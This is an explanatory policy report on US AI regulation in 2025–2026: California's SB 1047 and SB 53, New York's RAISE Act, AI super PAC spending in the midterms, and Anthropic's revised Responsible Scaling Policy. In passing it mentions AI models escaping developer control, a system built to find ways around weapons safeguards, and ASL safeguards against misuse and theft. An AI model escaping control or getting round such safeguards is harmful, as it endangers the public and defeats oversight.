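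Concern for start-ups can't fully explain this campaign, because the Utah bill placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The administration could still object that a large developer would have to comply with several slightly different laws, and point out that the bills had organised support from outside. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* describes advocacy groups based in Washington and San Francisco that commissioned polls and campaigned for the bills in Utah and Tennessee. That gives some support to Krishnan's complaint about a coordinated safety movement, though it doesn't show that the Republican sponsors were insincere or that Anthropic was directing them.

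### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a preemption statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train very large models. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and similar laws.

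On 19 November Trahan proposed turning that ban into "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the new Congress is unlikely to adopt the broad version that Sacks wanted.

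Federal agencies have not settled the matter either. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, and the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on the Justice Department and xAI lawsuits against the act. The administration has had more success in persuading states to weaken their laws than in winning legal authority to override them.

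### Anthropic's position on SB 1047

SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire independent auditors. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic's position shifted as the bill changed.

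In July 2024 Anthropic sent the legislature a "Support If Amended" letter. The company objected to "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state could tell developers which precautions to take and punish them before anything had gone wrong. It preferred deterrence, in which developers would write their own safety protocols and courts would consider the quality of those protocols if a model caused a catastrophe.

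Legislators then removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He praised the incentives the amended bill created, but complained that some of the powers Anthropic disliked had moved to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

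Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, got much of what it asked for, and then gave the result lukewarm approval. Critics can fairly say that it helped remove some of the bill's strongest provisions, but not that it asked Newsom for a veto.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September anyway. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it didn't account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted much of his message in its analysis of SB 53. In those passages he wrote that the state should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He didn't argue that companies were already regulating themselves well enough. He may have had other reasons for the veto, since many companies and investors were lobbying against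 the bill, but his stated reasons don't support the self-governance thesis.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended a system based on transparency. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have many more duties.

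A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, whether it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these measures.

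When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security information but must describe and justify the redactions.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow enough that the theft of a model doesn't count if nobody is hurt. Frontier developers also may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

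Only the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. They apply to large frontier developers that do not publish or report what the law requires, make false statements about risk, or fail to follow their own frameworks.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress. As passed, the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Hochul negotiated much lower limits before signing it that December. Illinois legislators have also considered a bill on frontier developers, SB 315.

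| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that use over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers that pass 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
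| Main duties | Safety protocols, shutdown capability, independent audits; no release of unreasonably risky models | Published framework and risk summaries | Published safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

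The difference in penalties is large. For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a later one.

### Who bears the cost

Sacks said that the state laws Anthropic supports would hurt start-ups. Under SB 53, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue has no duties if it builds an app on Claude or adapts someone else's model, because it counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 computing operations itself.

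Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, but even at a quarter of the price, one training run would cost more than the start-up earns in a year.

Investors could pay for it, and some young AI companies have raised far more than that. The start-up would then have to publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. But it would not face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

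A developer just above the $500 million threshold has a better reason to complain. If full compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of that developer's revenue, but only 0.01% for a company with $20 billion in revenue, a cautious figure for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's additional cost would probably be smaller still, since it published safety policies and risk assessments before the law required them. The law therefore takes a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue, as the theory of regulatory capture predicts. But a competitor with half a billion dollars in annual revenue can afford to train a frontier model, and $2 million is a small part of what such a model costs, so the law seems very unlikely to drive anyone out of the market.

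Critics could reply that the law will eventually cover more companies. In SB 53, the legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. Computing is also getting cheaper, so more companies will pass 10^26 operations even if the law stays the same. A start-up planning several years ahead could reasonably worry about this. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. Legislators also narrowed the bill's reach during its passage by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

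Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, worry that their frameworks may look weak beside those of companies that control access, because they can't monitor every user or withdraw a model once people have copied it. Business groups including CCIA asked legislators to state that a developer has no duties for models that outsiders have substantially changed, but SB 53 doesn't say so explicitly. The law does limit the risk to these developers, because it requires them to report only incidents they discover and sets no minimum standard for their safeguards.

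The same groups also complained that SB 53 exempted too many small developers. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. This is almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint, since their proposal could have placed start-ups under the main duties, from which the final law spares them. By December 2026 CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was warning that inconsistent state rules would be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His warning covered state technology laws generally, including rules on age verification, and is a much stronger argument than the case against SB 53 alone.

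The most persuasive evidence of self-interest is that SB 53 largely requires what Anthropic already did. A company that has already paid for safety work benefits when its competitors must pay for it too. Anthropic told legislators that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers followed. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said Anthropic "actually already does" one of the things the bill requires, and argued that other large companies could do the same.

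Anthropic said almost as much in its letter, warning that without the law, laboratories might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Its commercial interest here is mainly in stopping other large developers from saving money on safety. Google and Meta would hardly notice the cost of complying. SB 53 would have been a poor way for Anthropic to get rid of small competitors.

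### What SB 53 shows about self-governance

Both sides of the argument over the self-governance thesis can cite SB 53. Opponents of the thesis can point out that a laboratory with a good reputation for safety publicly supported a binding law, and that the law passed. The legislature also addressed the thesis directly. It acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. So California's lawmakers used the companies' policies as a model for legislation.

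The law also made those policies enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment, but now California can fine it. The fines are small for a company of Anthropic's size, but a lawsuit by the Attorney General would also bring publicity and legal costs.

Supporters of the thesis can reply that the companies still decide what their frameworks say. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not prevent a change like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. The state has made the companies' promises enforceable but lets the companies choose what to promise. SB 53 also does not ban any releases, while the bill it replaced would have banned some.

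Whether this counts as weak rules replacing strong ones depends on what would have happened otherwise. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so in 2025 the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. Legislators also weakened SB 53 that year by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee wrote that these changes were made to address opponents' concerns, and Anthropic was a supporter. The stronger evidence against Anthropic is that it asked legislators the previous summer to remove SB 1047's pre-harm enforcement. But that was ordinary lobbying, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's published policies made legislators or the governor think a weaker law was enough. Anthropic encouraged that view in its letter by presenting existing practice as the standard to write into law, but neither Newsom's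 veto message nor the findings in SB 53 give it as a reason for asking less of the industry.

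## The super PACs for and against AI regulation, 2025 to 2026

While the White House was pressing states to drop their AI bills, AI investors and executives were trying to influence who would sit in the next Congress by funding super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest AI super PAC is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and supports candidates who want light, national regulation. Later that year, two former members of Congress founded Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit at the centre of that network, on the condition that none of it pay for election campaigns.

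### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. As Sledge explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and rewarded allies and possible allies in both parties. Zac Moffatt, a Republican operative, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative and former Fairshake spokesman, run Leading the Future, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

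The main super PAC passes much of the money it raises to two affiliates. American Mission supports Republicans, and Think Big supports Democrats. A non-profit, Build American AI, can run adverts about issues without disclosing its donors.

The network has a separate affiliate for each party, so it can tell different voters opposite things. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. The network paid for one advert that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Many adverts on either side of the AI dispute don't mention AI. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one that praises an Oregon congresswoman for "standing up to big pharma".

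Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In its first campaign announcement, Leading the Future (2025) promised to support candidates who wanted a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which could describe a strict law or a very weak one. Build American AI has been more specific, opposing state-level rules and urging Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework for preempting state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

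When the group launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow Sacks's position on regulation. The White House was still annoyed, because the group had hired a Democrat and planned to help elect others. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes an NBC News report in which a person familiar with Trump's thinking called this "a slap in the face". Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state AI rules, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

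### Who pays for it

Most of the disclosed money comes from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

Leading the Future claims to have raised far more than its election filings show. It said the network had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but the main super PAC reported $50.3 million for that year, according to HR NEWS. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, and the Brockmans have given $25 million together. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the super PAC raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz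 and its founders. Its filings thus showed about $75 million by the end of March, while the group claimed over $140 million for the whole network.

The non-profit may hold part of the difference, and some of it was probably pledges, which donors can withdraw. Brockman later backed out of giving a further $25 million.

The super PAC passed $13 million to its affiliates in the first quarter, including $3 million to a state committee in Florida. In the second quarter it gave $10 million each to American Mission and Think Big and had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The money is harder to follow after that. The network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026),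 which summarises Sledge's investigation.

The super PAC's two main donors both have a financial interest in OpenAI, Anthropic's largest direct competitor. Brockman helps run the company, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it. OpenAI says it is independent of the super PAC, although the Los Angeles Times notes that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. Brockman's donations do not fully reflect the company's position, since OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026.

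### What the group attacked

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, and it attacked him over the bill. Think Big called the bill "ideological and politically motivated", and Lonsdale dismissed Bores as a "random legislator in New York state" who wanted to "harass and slow us down", according to Common Dreams. The first television advert against him, in December 2025, said the bill would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats", cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. None of these attacks named Anthropic.

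The advert also attacked the wider AI safety movement by association, saying that groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing Bores. Popular Information calls this claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest for fraud.

In June 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project linked Build American AI to fake social media accounts. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and posted memes that promoted violence to stop AI. Build American AI said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. An account like this makes everyone who worries about AI look dangerous, including people with no connection to Anthropic.

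Sacks criticised Anthropic by name in October 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that critics accused the company of using regulation to hinder competition, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

Anthropic may still have been the reason the super PAC exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that without Anthropic's efforts to pass state laws, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He is probably giving Anthropic too much credit, because Andreessen Horowitz was already fighting SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic was still asking legislators to weaken it.

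### Public First Action and Anthropic's money

Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First as a counterweight to Leading the Future. The two networks have similar structures. Public First Action is a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy and doesn't have to name its donors. It works with three super PACs: Public First, which is bipartisan; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

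On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. It explained that AI was improving quickly, Congress had no framework in prospect, and "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side. It wanted the money to support four policies:

- transparency rules for frontier developers;
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards;
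- controls on exports of AI chips;
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, and said transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

Many journalists assumed the gift would pay for election campaigns. Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred this use from the start. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. Until then,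 Public First had looked better funded for the elections than it was, and neither it nor Anthropic had corrected the reports.

The gift can still affect elections despite the restriction. A non-profit like Public First Action can't have election campaigning as its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that campaigning must be less than half of its spending. If it spent $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections without reaching that limit. Issue adverts can also help a politician. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards.

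Anthropic's executives and employees gave directly to the super PACs. In the second quarter of 2026, they contributed much of the roughly $3.4 million raised by the Public First super PAC, including $1 million from Amodei. Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which received nearly $10 million more from Public First Action. Most of the money behind Jobs and Democracy that quarter therefore came through a non-profit with undisclosed donors, so objections to Leading the Future's secrecy apply here too.

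Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July and this time said publicly that neither donation could be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). It also asked for much stronger regulation than it had in February, writing that transparency alone was now "insufficient" and that governments should be able to fine companies, check their safety claims, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

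### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat on 23 June 2026. According to Rogelberg, super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Sledge, who counts only the two main networks, puts the total at $21.3 million. By both counts, supporters of regulation spent much more than its opponents.

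Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Neither AI network had spent heavily to elect Lasher. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either, and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

It's hard to tell how much the $8 million mattered. Lasher was expected to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Attack adverts may have lost Bores votes, but more than twice as much AI money supported him. Separating these effects would take detailed polling from before and after the adverts. Democratic voters chose a candidate who promised AI regulation, so the result doesn't show that they rejected it.

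Kovacevich said that both networks were partly using the race to send other politicians a signal. The race showed that writing an AI law can attract $8 million of hostile advertising, but also $19 million of support. The attacks might still frighten legislators more than the support reassures them, because they can't be sure that anyone would spend that much to defend them.

Leading the Future won, but two of its donors withdrew further support, and an opposing group said the attacks had helped it raise money. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers credited a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour regulation. OpenAI's employees objected strongly to the Bores campaign, and Brockman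 then cancelled his planned second donation. In October, Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both withdrawals. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

### The November results

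Both networks spent most heavily on primaries, where advertising can greatly help an unfamiliar candidate and where the winner in a safe seat is almost certain to reach Congress. Al Olszewski, a Montana Republican, lost his primary by 30 points after a super PAC funded by Brockman spent $877,000 on adverts for his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate like him had no chance against so much spending.

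By late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. It may also have wanted to avoid angering whichever party won.

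After the vote on 3 November, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million in total. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 (85%) had won and two were in races still uncalled. Ten of the 17 Public First supported (59%) had won. These win rates are a poor measure of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future had supported many candidates in safe seats.

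| Candidate | Network in support | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida governor | Leading the Future | Over $2 million | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina House | Leading the Future | Over $500,000 | Lost |
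| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana House | Leading the Future | Over $500,000 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida House | Leading the Future | Over $300,000, in the primary | Won |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California House | Public First | $3 million | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina House | Public First | Over $1.6 million, in the primary | Won |

Graham's defeat was the most embarrassing for the industry, because Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Carson's conclusion that "being pro-data center can't help you". Public First could also celebrate the election of Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an advocate of Colorado's AI law. But several Republicans it had supported lost, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who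 lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

Voters had many reasons to reject Republicans that were unrelated to AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* cites anger about rising prices and the war in Iran. Still, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll result, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters. People may have come to care more about it by November, but answers to a question about AI and data centres together also reflect worries about electricity bills and nearby construction, which give little guidance on what a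 law about frontier models should require.

The candidates these super PACs supported also did not always agree with them. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting him. McAdams, one of its biggest beneficiaries, asked for "federal guardrails" and said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican Senate candidate in Oklahoma, so at least one of them must have misjudged him or supported him for reasons other than his position on frontier AI.

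Leading the Future can still get much of what it wants if Congress does nothing. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Winning allies in both parties is a sensible way to block or weaken a bill, even if those allies disagree about almost everything else. It is less useful for preemption, which also requires Congress to pass a law.

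### What the spending reveals

Leading the Future's donors would have had much less reason to fund it if they had thought that voluntary policies had satisfied Congress and the states. The super PAC spent more on defeating Bores, whose law turns safety policies like Anthropic's into legal duties, than on any other candidate. This is good evidence that the donors took the possibility of binding rules seriously.

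The spending doesn't show that the donors thought strict AI laws were likely. Suppose an investor owns $10 billion of shares in AI companies and expects a strict law to reduce their value by 5%, or $500 million. Spending $50 million to prevent the law is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the law passing by more than ten percentage points, for example from 20% to below 10%. With $50 billion of shares, a reduction of just over two points would be enough. Wealthy donors can therefore rationally spend money to prevent laws they don't expect to pass. They may also want other things, such as permission to build data centres. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center considers this a main driver of the spending, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

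The self-governance thesis could still be true despite this evidence, because investors may worry about new laws even when demand for them has weakened. If Anthropic's example had cut the chance of a strict law from 60% to 30%, Leading the Future would still have had good reason to spend money opposing one.

Opponents' arguments are more informative than the sums. If Anthropic's good behaviour were making regulation look unnecessary, opponents would probably say that the laboratories already police themselves. Instead, the advert against Bores was about bureaucrats, jobs and a badly designed law, and Leading the Future publicly emphasised China and the need for one national standard. This counts somewhat against the thesis. But adverts are written for voters, and lobbyists may use different arguments in private meetings with senators.

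Anthropic's $40 million could also be seen, more suspiciously, as an attempt to buy influence over rules that the company expects to come anyway. Some of the policies it listed would help its business. Export controls make it harder for Chinese competitors to buy chips, and in July Anthropic also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which another developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such action would directly protect Anthropic's products. The gift was also affordable, at 0.2% of the company's $20 billion in annual revenue.

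On the other hand, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to fine it and block its releases, which could cost it far more than $40 million. It would presumably rather help write these rules than leave them to a hostile legislator, which is a reason to read carefully any bill it supports. But a company that wanted to keep governing itself could have saved its money and let Leading the Future fight the legislation.

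## Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, twelve days after announcing its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic ended its general promise to stop developing a model if the safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that day, the company now promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors.

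### What Anthropic had promised

When Anthropic introduced the RSP in 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) reprints the line.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last to include the pledge. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities it had listed in advance. If a model had one of these abilities, or Anthropic couldn't rule it out, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

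The list included the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model with this ability needed ASL-3 safeguards, which meant controls that persistent misusers would struggle to get around and security that could stop most criminals and terrorists from stealing the model. If these weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same protection. If the substitutes failed, it would withdraw or delete the model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

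Anthropic's pledge to pause never required certainty that its AI was safe, and the company expected substitute measures to make harsher steps rare. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) made the policy sound stricter than it was by describing it as a "binary trigger" that would stop training without that certainty.

By 2026 the pledge mattered mainly for future models. Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so it no longer risked having to pause training for lack of them. It intended ASL-4 safeguards to protect models from theft by governments as well as criminals, but had left most of the details for later.

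A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

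| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Models that could help expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse |
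| Models that could dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case that the risks are acceptable | Security research, close monitoring of AI development inside the company, and a Risk Report with outside review |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Substitutes, then withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

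The change is large for models that could help with the worst weapons. If a model could help experts cause far more damage than COVID-19 did, the old policy required a new, tougher level of protection. Anthropic can now release such a model with safeguards like those it already has, but it must publish its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic does this in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed information a safety researcher would need. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults about the policy. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request external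 reviews and to approve the reviewers, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026).

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's safety goals, which the company describes as public but not "hard commitments". One demanding goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), set in February, was to build a system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. The deadline was January 2027, and the company announced in October that it had succeeded. Another goal was merely to launch some ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April. The company wrote both goals and judged for itself whether it had met them.

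The remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

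Suppose Anthropic builds a model like this and its nearest competitor is a year behind. Anthropic must hold the model back while it improves the safeguards. If the competitor has almost caught up eight months later, the obligation ends, even if the safeguards are still inadequate. If three companies are equally advanced and one is careless, Anthropic has no obligation to delay. People who fear an AI race would probably want a pause most in that case. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the careless company would set the pace.

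In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. It still rewrites the policy often, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, according to the changelog in that month's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of unclear test results, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and safeguards that one company would struggle to provide alone.

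The test results were unclear partly because Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had come out before it finished. Anthropic had hoped to use the thresholds to convince other companies and governments to act, but this was hard to do when it was unsure of the risk itself.

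On the third problem, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge included that government action on safety had been slow, that policymakers now prioritized competitiveness and growth, and that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It didn't mention Sacks, Leading the Future or its dispute with the Pentagon that month over limits on the use of its models, and nothing in the announcement shows that any of the attacks caused the change.

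Competition was at least as important in Anthropic's explanation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In the policy, Anthropic called this a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what every developer does, and a company that pauses alone may only fall behind less careful ones.

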